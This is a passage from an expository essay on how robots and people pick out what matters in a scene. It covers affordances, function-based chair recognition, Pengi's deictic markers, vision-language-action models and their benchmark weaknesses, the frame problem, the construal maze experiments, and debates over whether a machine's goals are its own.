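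The same reasoning can fill in what the camera can't see. In Cooper et al.'s *Divided We Fall*, a program works out whether each visible fragment of a structure would be stable by itself. If a fragment would fall, the program infers a hidden connection to another part. The kitchen robot could use this when it sees only the top half of a mug above the cereal box. Half a mug would not hang in the air, so something behind the box must be supporting it.

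Brand and colleagues also worked through a harder case, a sculpture of three rods and nine cables in which no rod touches another. They start with a leaning rod that looks as though it should fall. Scanning up the rod, they find a cable that stops it from falling in the direction it leans, then two more that stop it from falling outward or inward. Three cables at the bottom stop it from sliding away. But each cable is attached to another rod, which needs the same kind of explanation. By the end, every part has a function and indirectly holds itself up.

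To escape this circle, they move the camera above the sculpture and look for threefold symmetry, reasoning that symmetry is a way of making forces cancel out. This seems incomplete to me as physics. A pencil standing on its point is symmetrical and the forces on it balance, but the slightest touch knocks it over. A full explanation would also have to show that the cables pull the rods back after a small push.

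Machines have more visual clues than sculptures. Two meshed gears appear in the image as neighbouring regions that turn in opposite directions. A knob that sticks out of the middle of a wheel is probably an axle, but one near the rim is probably a handle that a person can use to turn the wheel. Brand and colleagues had catalogued nearly 40 kinds of connection, with each one's function and typical appearance. They also recorded how their vision routines go wrong. If a routine reports a gap between two parts, the gap is real, but parts that seem to touch may only be close together. Looking from another viewpoint usually settles it. In 1992 they were still building the system that would use this knowledge, so their account of machines is an analysis of how the system would work, not a test result.

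People may judge support in a similar way. Zhou, Smith and colleagues propose that someone deciding whether one block supports another imagines removing the first block and simulates what would happen. They tested this model in three experiments with towers of blocks.

None of this needs a homunculus, since comparing a centre of gravity with the edges of a tin takes only two subtractions. However, engineers supplied the physics and the catalogue of connections. The programs show how a machine could use such knowledge to make sense of a scene, but not how it could acquire it.

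### What stairs offer to legs

Brand and colleagues adopted the psychologist James Gibson's idea that people see a scene in terms of possible actions. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for a possibility for action that an object offers to a particular agent. A cup affords drinking to a person but not to a fish. Affordances can also be harmful. For example, a cliff edge affords falling.

An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, so it has to be measured against the agent's body. In *Perceiving Affordances*, William Warren (1984) showed short and tall men pictures of stairs and asked which they could climb without using their hands. Both groups put the limit at a step about 0.88 times their leg length. That is about 70 centimetres for an 80-centimetre leg and 84 for a 95-centimetre leg, so only the man with longer legs could climb a 75-centimetre step this way. Similarly,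 if the kitchen robot's gripper opens to 8 centimetres, it can't grasp a 9-centimetre mug round the body, though it may be able to hold it by the handle.

Gibson also claimed, more controversially, that people perceive affordances directly. He thought the light reaching a moving observer contains enough information to specify them, so that the brain doesn't need to infer them from a poor image and stored knowledge.

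Some cases fit his account well. Suppose a trolley of width *s* is rolling toward someone at speed *v* from distance *d*. The angle it takes up in their view is roughly *s*/*d*, and that angle grows at a rate of *sv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time until the trolley hits them. A trolley 8 metres away moving at 2 metres a second and one 4 metres away moving at 1 metre a second will both arrive in 4 seconds. The observer can get this time from the image without knowing the trolley's size, distance or speed.

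Gibson extended the claim to postboxes, which he said afford letter-posting for people in a community with a postal service. The claim is much less convincing here. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1981), in *How Direct Is Visual Perception?*, objected that the theory is trivial unless it limits which properties an observer can pick up from the light. Otherwise, whenever a person perceives something, one can say that they picked up the property of being that thing. A disused postbox that nobody empties would reflect the same light as one in use.

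The two sides partly mean different things by "computed". Even the trolley calculation requires a division, which something in the brain or the robot has to carry out. Gibson could accept this if the division uses only information in the light. The remaining disagreement is about how many affordances are like the trolley and how many are like the postbox. A kitchen contains both kinds: the robot could perhaps get the width of a gap from the image alone, but the light from a white bottle may not reveal whether it contains milk or bleach.

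### Finding a chair by trying to sit on it

Chairs vary so much in shape that a program would need a very long list of models to match them all. Stark and Bowyer (1991) wrote a program that takes a three-dimensional description of an object's surfaces and checks whether the object could do what a chair does, without using a model of any chair.

The program uses five kinds of test. It measures the angles between surfaces, since a seat should be roughly parallel to the floor, and their dimensions, since a seat must be a suitable size and height. A position test checks, for example, that the surface serving as a back is above the seat and close to it. A clearance test checks that there is free space for the sitter's body and legs. A stability test finds the points where the object touches the ground and checks that its centre of mass is above the area they enclose. The program then repeats this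 check with imaginary weight at various places on the seat, which shifts the centre of mass.

Each test of angle or size gives a score between 0 and 1. Woods, Cook and colleagues, in *Learning Membership Functions in a Function-Based Object Recognition System*, use the example of seat height, where anything from 0.45 to 0.55 metres might score 1. Outside this range, the score falls steadily to zero. If it reached zero at 0.65 metres, a seat at 0.60 would score 0.5. The program multiplies the scores, so if the object also scored 0.8 for width and 1 for everything else, it would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 as a chair. A zero on any test rules the object out. The designers first set the ranges by hand. Woods and colleagues then wrote a component that learned them from examples with known scores, and the program recognised objects about as well as before.

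Stark and Bowyer tested the program on more than 100 objects, and it largely agreed with people about which were chairs. In *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, they tested a later version on more than 250 objects, and it also largely agreed with people. It differed from them most on objects that could serve a category's function in some unusual position but that people wouldn't call by the category's name. For example, a sturdy waste bin isn't a chair, but a person can turn it over and sit on it. Classifying the bin as a chair is a mistake if the job is to name things the way people do, but it is a good suggestion if a guest needs a seat and all the chairs are taken.

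Ho (2022), in *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance*, also criticizes the program for having separate definitions for conventional chairs and for the Balans chair, on which the sitter half kneels with the shins on a pad. Ho thinks a proper account of what chairs are for would cover both, since both let a person sit. The criticism is fair, because the program tests for features that usually make sitting possible, and a designer who had not heard of kneeling chairs would have left out their features.

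Shape also can't show whether a seat will support someone, so a cardboard model of a chair could pass all five tests. In *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties* (Stark, 1994), the analysis of shape only suggests a function and produces a plan for testing it by pressing on the parts that would have to bear weight. *Function from visual analysis and physical interaction* (Sutton, Stark and Bowyer, 1998) describes a version that plans such interactions with furniture and dishes. A robot could similarly tilt a mug to see whether it is already full.

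### The bee chasing me

A robot that has found a mug still has to keep track of it. The obvious method is to give every object a number and store facts such as "MUG-17 is on SHELF-2". Philip Agre and David Chapman tried a different method in their program Pengi, described in *Pengi* (1987). The program played a video game in which a penguin runs through a maze of ice blocks while bees try to kill it. The penguin can kick a block so that it slides and crushes a bee, and a bee can do the same to the penguin.

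Pengi represented whatever mattered by its role in what the penguin was doing, for example as "the bee chasing me" or "the block I'm pushing", and had no names for individual bees. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, from the Greek for pointing. Words such as "here" and "you" work similarly, since what they refer to depends on who says them and when.

In outline, a program of this kind connects a role to a thing on the screen as follows:

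1. It searches the image for something that looks like a bee and puts a marker on it. The marker is a pointer to a place in the image.
2. It checks whether this bee is heading for the penguin. If not, it moves the marker to another bee and checks again.
3. Once the marker is on a suitable bee, the rules about "the bee chasing me" use its position, for example to measure how far away it is or whether a block lies between it and the penguin.
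4. The visual system moves the marker along with the bee, so the program doesn't have to find it again at every step.
5. If the bee dies or turns away, the program frees the marker and starts searching again.

The rules never change. For example, the rule "If the bee chasing me is just beyond the block beside me, kick the block" works for any bee and any block.

With numbered objects, the same rule would need variables for the bee and the block, and a simple program would try every combination, so 10 bees and 40 blocks would mean checking 400 pairs at each moment. A program with roles checks one bee and one block. The visual search that places the markers still does some of this work, but it can examine many parts of the image at once and only has to run when a role is vacant. The program also doesn't have to learn about each bee separately.

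*Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes Chapman's next program, Sonja, which takes advice from a human as it controls a woman warrior in a dungeon with monsters and magic amulets. In one scene, the adviser tells Sonja to go in and get the amulet. Three amulets are visible, two inside a room and one outside, right beside the warrior. "Go in" only makes sense for an amulet in the room, so Sonja has to see which ones the walls enclose. It chooses one of the two inside and heads for the doorway. A ghost is blocking the way, so Sonja kills it first, although the adviser didn't mention the ghost.

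Sonja then starts on a demon, and the adviser suggests using a knife. A knife can open a locked door or kill a monster, but it works only once. The scene has no locked door. A demon is more dangerous than a ghost because its fireballs travel fast, and killing it with ordinary throwing stars takes three of them and a couple of seconds. So Sonja throws the knife at the demon. If there had been a locked door and no monsters, the same instruction would have meant opening the door. Chapman stresses that Sonja can't treat instructions as lines of a program, since it may have to do any amount of other work before carrying one out.

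This approach has problems when the task depends on something out of view, because a marker has to be somewhere in the image. If the kitchen robot leaves the room to ask whether the person wants ice, it can no longer mark "the mug I'm going to fill" in the image and has to remember where the mug was. It may also return to find two identical mugs on the counter, one of which it had rinsed. Both fit the description "a clean-looking mug within reach", and the image doesn't show which one was rinsed. A record of MUG-17's position and the fact that it is clean would have helped.

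Describing a scene by role can also hinder learning. Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) found that a reinforcement learner in a simple world of blocks did worse when it represented the blocks by role than when it had a plain list of facts about every block. They had expected the opposite, and titled their paper *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. Part of the reason is probably that a learner with only a few markers can represent two situations identically even though they call for different actions.

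### Six objects and three goals

A robot's description of a kitchen changes greatly with the task. Suppose the kitchen contains six objects, and the robot's goal is to fetch water, put out a pan of burning oil, or tidy up. Each entry gives an object's role and the properties that matter for that role.

| Object | Fetch water | Put out burning oil | Tidy up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | container: empty, clean, graspable | no role, unless it is full of water near the pan | thing to put away: clean or dirty |
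| Tap | source: reachable, room for a mug under it | danger: water spreads burning oil | means of rinsing: dripping or fully off |
| Cereal box | obstacle: position, weight | fuel: distance from the flames | thing to put away: open or closed |
| Newspaper | no role | fuel: distance from the flames | rubbish, perhaps: finished with or not |
| Pan lid | no role, unless in the way | cover: wider than the pan, heatproof | thing to put away: clean, which pan it fits |
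| Tea towel | means of drying the mug: clean, dry | fuel: distance from the flames | thing to hang up: damp or dry |

A perfect recogniser would produce the same six names for all three goals. The robot also can't work out the objects' roles from appearance alone. To see the tap as a danger, it needs a world model that includes what water does to burning oil. Whether the newspaper is rubbish depends on what someone else wants, which the robot would have to infer.

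Many of the properties in the table are simple to measure. For example, the robot can check that a 26-centimetre lid is wide enough to cover a 24-centimetre pan. But it only has a reason to compare their widths once it is looking for a cover, and the table doesn't show how it would find the right properties to measure in a kitchen with hundreds of objects.

### Robots that learned from the web

A vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movements, whereas engineers wrote the rules for chairs and bees by hand. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the term in *RT-2*. They took a network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots, with the movements written as strings of numbers.

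One version of the model could infer which object to pick up as an improvised hammer, and chose a rock. It also chose an energy drink for someone who was tired. Stark and Bowyer wrote tests for affordances of this kind, but nobody had written one for hammers. The robot could apply the movements from its robot recordings to new objects, so it could pick up the rock, but the web data didn't teach it new movements, such as swinging the rock to drive in a nail.

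Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics-ER model, when shown a coffee mug, could find a suitable two-finger grasp on the handle and a safe path toward it. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Given a broad instruction, the model first produces a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. The description identifies an object by its role in the task. This is close to what Agre and Chapman had in mind, except that the network learned to do it from examples.

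Physical Intelligence also listed the robot's failures. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Its arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. The company suggested that more memory would help with tasks that involve moving between rooms or remembering where things are. So Pengi's difficulty with things out of view remained, even though a trained network had replaced the hand-written rules.

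Other researchers found a more basic problem. Several models had scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings, and success rates fell sharply, in some settings to zero. Some models still made grasping movements when an irrelevant object had replaced the target, and even when the instruction was nonsense. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm, reduced success from 95 per cent to below 30.

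These models seem never to have needed their instructions in training, because the scene alone was enough to determine the right movements. The same would be true of a robot that was only ever asked for a mug. The models' failures show that a high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a robot sees a scene in terms of what it has been asked to do. But these models had trained on a small set of simulated tasks, so their failures don't show that the robots in Physical Intelligence's kitchens were ignoring their instructions.

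The six objects would make a better test. An experimenter could leave them where they are and change only the instruction, then keep the instruction and replace the large lid with one that is too small. If a robot reached for the lid only when there was a fire, and looked for something else when the lid didn't fit, it would be responding to what the lid offered for the task.

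## Selecting what matters in a scene

Dennett tells a story in *Cognitive Wheels* about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never works out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out too.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The next robot, R2D1, labels side effects as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, explaining to its designers that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", each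 of which it first has to find and put on a list.

All three robots face the relevance problem of finding what matters to a task without first examining everything. A better world model wouldn't have saved them. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of every effect of its actions. It would have a record that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997, and another that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996. R1D1 needs the first record and has to find it among all the others before the bomb explodes.

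### The narrower problem in logic

People often call this the frame problem, but John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced that name in 1969 for something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red chair blue and then moves it into the garden. The rules imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour.

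A programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. But almost every pairing of an action with a property needs a rule like this, so a program with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000 of them. A much shorter alternative is a default rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding facts never removes a conclusion, and the program must drop its conclusion that the chair's colour is unchanged if it learns that someone moved the chair into a pot of paint. Logicians have since developed systems that allow such exceptions, and the encyclopedia describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

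That solution does not fix R1D1's problem. Dennett notes that with an early version of the default, a program planning his midnight snack would carry the plate to the table and leave the turkey in the kitchen, because nobody had stated that the turkey moves with the plate. Later systems can derive side effects like this one, but they still have to select which ones are worth deriving.

Philosophers disagree about how closely the two problems are related. *Frame Problem* (Lormand 1998) describes the wider objections to computational theories of mind as only superficially related to the original problem, and *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow 2013) distinguishes six versions. Dennett thinks the logicians' problem arises from one way of tackling the wider one, and that solving it may only move the difficulty elsewhere.

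### What a simplified description is worth

People cross cluttered kitchens without thinking about most of what is in them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed a formula for what they should think about. A construal is a simplified description of a situation that keeps only some of its details for planning. In this theory, the details are causes and effects, such as that anyone who walks into the chair will have to stop. The value of a construal is

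value = utility of the plan it produces − cost of the details kept.

The planner makes the plan as if the simplified description, or construal, were the whole truth, but the plan's utility depends on what happens when the planner follows it in the real situation. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to pull a coffee table across a living room. If the person's construal leaves out the couch, the plan will look fine until they back into the couch.

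Suppose the kitchen robot loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach the mug and 1 point for each object in its construal. The kitchen contains a chair, a bin and a table. If the robot leaves all three out of its construal, it plans a straight 6-step path, hits the chair, backs out, and ends up taking 14 steps.

| Objects kept | Steps really taken | Cost of objects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 0 | −14 |
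| chair | 8 | 1 | −9 |
| chair, bin | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| chair, bin, table | 8 | 3 | −11 |

The best construal keeps only the chair. The robot could also describe the bin and the table correctly, but knowing about them doesn't change its route. If the theory scored plans by the result the robot expects, the empty construal would score best, at −6, because a robot that ignores all obstacles always expects a short trip.

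The answer also depends on the penalty for each detail. Keeping the chair saves 6 steps, so if the penalty were 7 points per object, the robot would do better to keep nothing and hit the chair. Under this theory, it can therefore be sensible to ignore even things that will cause trouble.

To make predictions about people, Ho and colleagues assumed that people are more likely to use better construals but don't always do so. With the setting they chose in advance, a construal worth 1 point more than another is about 22,000 times as likely. They then calculated the probability that a person's construal includes a given object by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. In the kitchen, this probability is almost 1 for the chair and almost 0 for the bin.

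### What people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes on a computer screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of black walls at the centre and several blue obstacles. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. They could see the whole maze, so any differences in what they noticed had to come from the participants themselves.

In the first experiment, 161 people went through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should keep. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness was about 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the theory's predictions.

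In another experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles became invisible at the first step but still blocked the way, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand. On half of the trials, the experimenters stopped them after two steps and asked how aware they were of the obstacles. The results again matched the predictions.

In an ordinary maze, the obstacles that matter are mostly near a person's path, so people may just be noticing whatever is nearby. To test this, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected the choice of route. Half of the 156 participants rated their awareness of the obstacles, while the rest took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles in different places and had to say which one had been in the maze.

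In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the experimenters tried to follow the planning as it happened. They hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it, and recorded which obstacles people uncovered and for how long.

Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten other predictors. Some came from programs that search through possible routes, and others were simple distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the path. They put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one at a time, and measured how much worse the model fitted. The table gives some of the results, with larger numbers meaning that the fit worsened more when that predictor was removed.

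| Measure | Construal theory removed | Most important rival removed | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ordinary mazes | 499 | 1,080 | distance from path taken |
| Awareness, stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 | distance from best path |
| Awareness, special mazes | 484 | 72 | distance from path taken |
| Memory accuracy, special mazes | 112 | 6 | distance from path taken |
| Uncovering obstacles, ordinary mazes | 292 | 163 | distance from best path |

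In the ordinary mazes, distance from the path explained awareness better than the theory did. This is a real weakness in the first two experiments, because their results could mean that people just remember what they walked past. In the special mazes, distance was far less useful for predicting what people remembered, but the theory still predicted it.

Looking at a maze or moving through it could also affect memory without any planning. To check this, some new participants saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear, and others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after accounting for what these groups remembered, so planning itself seems to affect what people remember.

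### How to leave out a chair you don't know about

Giving the empty construal its score of −14 requires knowing that the chair is there. The formula compares simplified descriptions by what would happen in the real kitchen, so a planner that used it would need a complete description before it could choose a simple one. It would also have to compare 128 construals for seven obstacles, and more than a billion for 30 objects. This is R2D1's mistake again, since the robot would have to consider the bin to find out that it could ignore it.

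Ho and colleagues accept this. They found the best construals by having a computer try every combination, and they say this procedure isn't meant to describe how people find them. They explain what a good selection is and give evidence that people make one, but they leave open how anyone could do so.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects objects without comparing construals. It starts with only the thing that moves, the goal and whatever is the same in every scene. It plans a route as though the rest were empty space, then starts simulating movement along it. Before each simulated step, it checks the corresponding place in the real scene. If an object is in the way, the model adds it to its description and plans again from there. Objects that it added a while ago gradually drop out of memory.

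In the kitchen, the robot would imagine rolling straight toward the mug. Before the third step, say, it looks at the floor ahead and sees the chair. It adds the chair to its construal, plans a route around it, checks each step of the new route and finds nothing else in the way. The final construal includes the chair but not the bin or the table. It is the one that scored −9, and the robot reached it without calculating any scores.

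The two theories sometimes differ in what they include. Suppose two routes look equally short, but one has a hidden dead end. The earlier theory always includes the obstacle that causes the dead end, because it affects which route is best, while the just-in-time model includes it only if the simulation happens to start down that route.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data from Ho and colleagues. The two theories predicted memory accuracy in the special mazes about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for the older theory. Just-in-time better predicted which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model also kept fewer objects on average. However, when memory was plentiful but computing power was limited, it was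 more efficient to include everything from the start, presumably because each discovery forces the just-in-time model to plan again.

In another task, people saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted where it would land. One experiment used bumpers for which the theories made different predictions about memory. The ball would hit some of these, but they made no difference to which of five buckets it ended up in. Others made a large difference, but the ball hit them in only about half of the simulations. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted. The older theory, that people keep what is valuable, predicted the opposite. The just-in-time model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, compared with −0.65 for the older theory.

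This result counts slightly against the idea that people select what matters, because some of what they kept made no difference to the answer and was kept because it turned up in the simulation. But it also suggests why the selection takes so little computation. The model has no component that judges relevance, only a simulator and a check on whether something is in the way, and together they usually leave a short and useful list.

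Experience could shorten the list further. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for learned habits of attention to the older theory. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may ignore it. On the paper's simulated road, the best route avoids two patches of ice. An agent with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch, and one with a strong bias drives over both and may slide into a parked car. A habit of attention can therefore save effort, but it can also make an agent miss what matters when its surroundings change.

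The just-in-time model would probably have saved R1, but only if someone had added a check for dangerous things moving along with the battery. A robot that simulated pulling the wagon and looked at the wagon before each step would have the bomb in view the whole time, but the model checks for collisions, and the bomb doesn't collide with anything. In the mazes and the ball task, Chen and colleagues could build in the right check because only nearby objects had any effect. They acknowledge that their scenes were also static, that each had only a handful of relevant objects, and that the instructions told people which object to follow.

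### The case that no algorithm can do it

Critics of artificial intelligence think there will always be another check that someone has to add. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, gave an early version of the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. A fact is relevant only to some purpose. The weight of the pieces never matters in a game of chess, but it can matter to someone who manufactures chess sets.
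2. Almost any fact could matter in some situation, so nobody can list the relevant ones in advance.
3. A computer takes in separate facts that no purpose has organised. It must therefore either check every fact or use a rule to leave some out.
4. Checking every fact would never end, and a rule will sometimes leave out the fact that decides the matter.
5. The program could have different rules for different situations, but it would first have to recognise the situation it was in. To do that, it would need to know which features of the situation were relevant, which takes another rule, and so on without end.

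Dreyfus concludes that a program of facts and rules can't deal with everyday problems as people do. In an example he takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, someone about to bet on a horse reads in the newspaper that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and bets on another horse. A computer might have stored the fact that people often perform worse after a death in the family, but nobody would have thought to label it "horse racing". If the computer looked up everything about the jockey, it would also find that his second cousin had become a dogcatcher in another city, and have to work out whether that affected the race.

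Faster searching doesn't solve the problem of selecting what matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a search engine can find in a fraction of a second every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to give it the two words.

Dreyfus thinks the person at the races doesn't have this difficulty because wanting to win already affects how they see the situation. They don't collect neutral facts and then sort them. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus believes the frame problem comes partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour.

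Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion using the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite target and a limited set of possible steps between them. In a large world, information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and most problems are not so clearly defined. Before an organism can solve a problem there, it has to define it by picking out the aspects of its surroundings that matter.

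Jaeger's next premise is that an algorithm can't do this picking out. If choosing the relevant aspects is itself a problem for an algorithm, it needs its own definite set of options, and something has to choose the relevant options for that set. He takes the problem of relevance from John Vervaeke and colleagues, who discussed it in 2012. An algorithm, he argues, never faces it at all, because its programmers and its data have already fixed what its world contains. A larger network or more data would only give it a bigger small world. (He also argues that nothing can matter to a system that isn't alive, which is a separate claim about whose goals the system has.)

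### How far the argument reaches

Dreyfus's fourth step sets a high standard if it means that a machine must never miss a decisive fact. People regularly miss such facts. Dennett gives the familiar example of planning how to get a piano upstairs and finding halfway up that it won't go round the corner. A robot that sometimes overlooked a spoon in the mug would still be useful, and no worse than many people. Jerry Fodor replies, according to the encyclopedia, that human error may excuse a limit on what a system considers but doesn't explain where to put the limit. He is right, but the explanation now only has to cover selection that works most of the time.

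The weaker step is the claim that a computer must either check a fact or exclude it. Dreyfus thought people had a third option, since the background of a conversation or a game "is ignored without being excluded", and he denied that a computer could have such a background. But the just-in-time model does something very similar with the bin. The bin isn't in the model's description, but no rule has marked it as irrelevant. It stays in the scene, and the robot will take it into account if a change of route puts it in the way.

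This works for bins because the robot can look at the floor whenever it needs to. It doesn't help with the death of the jockey's mother, which can't be seen at the racecourse. To notice that, a machine would need something like what Taylor attributes to the gambler, a general sense of how people's lives go.

Training on large amounts of text and video seems to give models some ability to select what matters. Nobody labels the facts in a language model "horse racing", yet a current model will answer yes when asked whether a bereavement could affect a jockey's performance. However, the person asking has already connected the two. A better test would be to give the model several hundred facts about the day's runners and riders, including the bereavement, and ask only which horse to back. If it did well with many unusual facts of this sort, it would be hard to maintain that a machine can find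 only what someone has labelled for it.

Robots provide some evidence from outside language. Physical Intelligence's model cleaned unfamiliar kitchens without anyone listing what it should ignore in each one. This counts against the strongest reading of Dreyfus, according to which a machine in an unfamiliar room should either get lost in details or depend on a programmer for such a list. The language-model agents that repair software in 2026 are another case, since they often have to pick a few files to read out of thousands.

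These successes have limits. The robot had trained to clean, so its training could have taught it which kinds of thing usually matter in a kitchen. An agent that repairs software works on text files with helpful names, usually after someone has described the fault. A learned selection can also fail when the scene changes, as it did for the simulated robots that kept grasping after their target had gone. These cases don't show how such systems would cope with a kind of fact that had never mattered before, such as a note on the tap saying that the water isn't safe to drink.

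Jaeger could accept all of these results and say that the systems are still in a small world. But his regress depends on every selection being the solution to a problem that someone has already defined, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. A bacterium distinguishes nutrients from toxins through evolved mechanisms, without first defining a set of options. If evolution can produce a mechanism that responds to the right things, it isn't clear why training couldn't produce one in a network.

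The fixed format of a machine's data also doesn't prove that the machine can handle only situations someone listed in advance. A camera delivers the same number of brightness values whatever is in front of it, but an eye also has a fixed set of receptors, and people aren't limited to such a list. Jaeger would reply that an organism builds its own eyes and uses them to stay alive, while engineers supply a robot's camera and its task. That difference is real, but it concerns where the machinery came from and whom it serves. A robot could still be very good at noticing what matters to the person who wants the water.

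## Whether the goal belongs to the machine

A corkscrew serves the purpose of the person using it, and the kitchen robot may be no different. The person wants water and the engineers wanted a robot that would bring it, but the robot itself may want nothing. John Searle raised this kind of objection in 1980, in the paper that introduced his Chinese room thought experiment about understanding. He suggested that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because they treat tools as extensions of their own purposes.

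A purpose is original if a system has it in its own right, and derived if the system has it only through its makers or users. The words on a shopping list, for example, direct someone to the milk only because people use words that way. Searle thinks the states of a computer are like those words. If he is right, the robot's stored description, "full mug beside the person who asked", is about a mug only because the engineers interpret it that way.

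### A drinks machine in Panama

Dennett replied in 1987 with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a certain state, and it releases a drink. A worthless metal disc of the same size and weight has the same effect, but people call that a mistake. A company in Panama might then choose the machine because it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin with the same physical features. There, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the purpose of its state must depend on what people have chosen the machine to do.

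Searle could agree with all of this, since a drinks machine fits his view. But Dennett also applies it to people. He imagines someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The builder can't foresee most of what will happen, so the robot has to make its own plans to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots. If Searle is right, all its purposes still derive from the sleeper's. But Richard Dawkins had described people in much the same way, as survival machines that serve their genes. By the same reasoning, our purposes seem to be derived too.

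One weakness of the comparison is that the sleeper has a purpose to pass on, whereas natural selection has none. Searle can therefore say that people's purposes aren't derived from anything else's, and so must be original. But he then has to accept that a process without purposes can produce a system that has them, and training a network might do the same. Engineers do set up the training with a purpose in mind, but parents may also bring up a child to be a doctor, and the grown child's wish to be one is no less the child's own.

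Dennett's argument removes one reason for denying that a machine has a purpose of its own, namely that somebody else's purposes explain why the machine exists. It doesn't show that any machine has such a purpose.

### What training selects

Larry Wright offered one account of how natural selection could produce purposes. He proposed that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Similarly, behaviour is directed toward a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and happens *because* it tends to do so.

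A trained robot seems to pass this test. Suppose that early in training it sometimes reaches behind a cereal box at random. When this produces a mug, the training program strengthens the connections that led to the reach. The robot now reaches behind boxes because doing so has tended to produce mugs.

But the test also counts things as having a function when nobody thinks they do. In 1976 Christopher Boorse gave the example of a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying poisonous gas. The gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is its function.

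Ruth Millikan's account, from 1984, excludes the hose by requiring a history of copying. It can be set out for a frog that snaps at flies:

1. In the frog's ancestors, a certain nerve signal made the tongue shoot out.
2. When there was food in front of the frog, this fed it and helped it to have offspring.
3. The offspring inherited the same arrangement, because it had worked in this way.
4. The signal is therefore *supposed* to occur when food is there. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it, even if frogs can't tell pellets from flies.

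An inner state that directs behaviour is supposed to bring about whatever result explains why evolution kept states of that kind. A system can therefore have a goal it never reaches, since a state can fail every time to do what it is supposed to do.

Training a network fits this account less neatly. The usual method adjusts each connection according to how it contributed to the error, so the network has no offspring and no variants compete. Engineers do copy a successful network into thousands of robots, which is closer to what Millikan requires. Other philosophers have loosened the requirement. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama note that Justin Garson has extended selection to other levels and that Nicholas Shea allows several sources of function. If something can gain a function by surviving a process that keeps what works, without being copied, then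 a trained connection can have a function.

Dretske's account fits training best. In his pellet-pecking bird, learning connects an inner state to a movement because of what that state indicates. He contrasts this with a thermostat, where an engineer connected the metal strip to the heating because she knew what its bending indicates. Engineers usually don't know which states of a trained robot's network indicate a mug, and nobody chose to connect those states to the gripper. Training made the connection, as learning did in the bird, because the states correlated with mugs and reaching for mugs earned reward.

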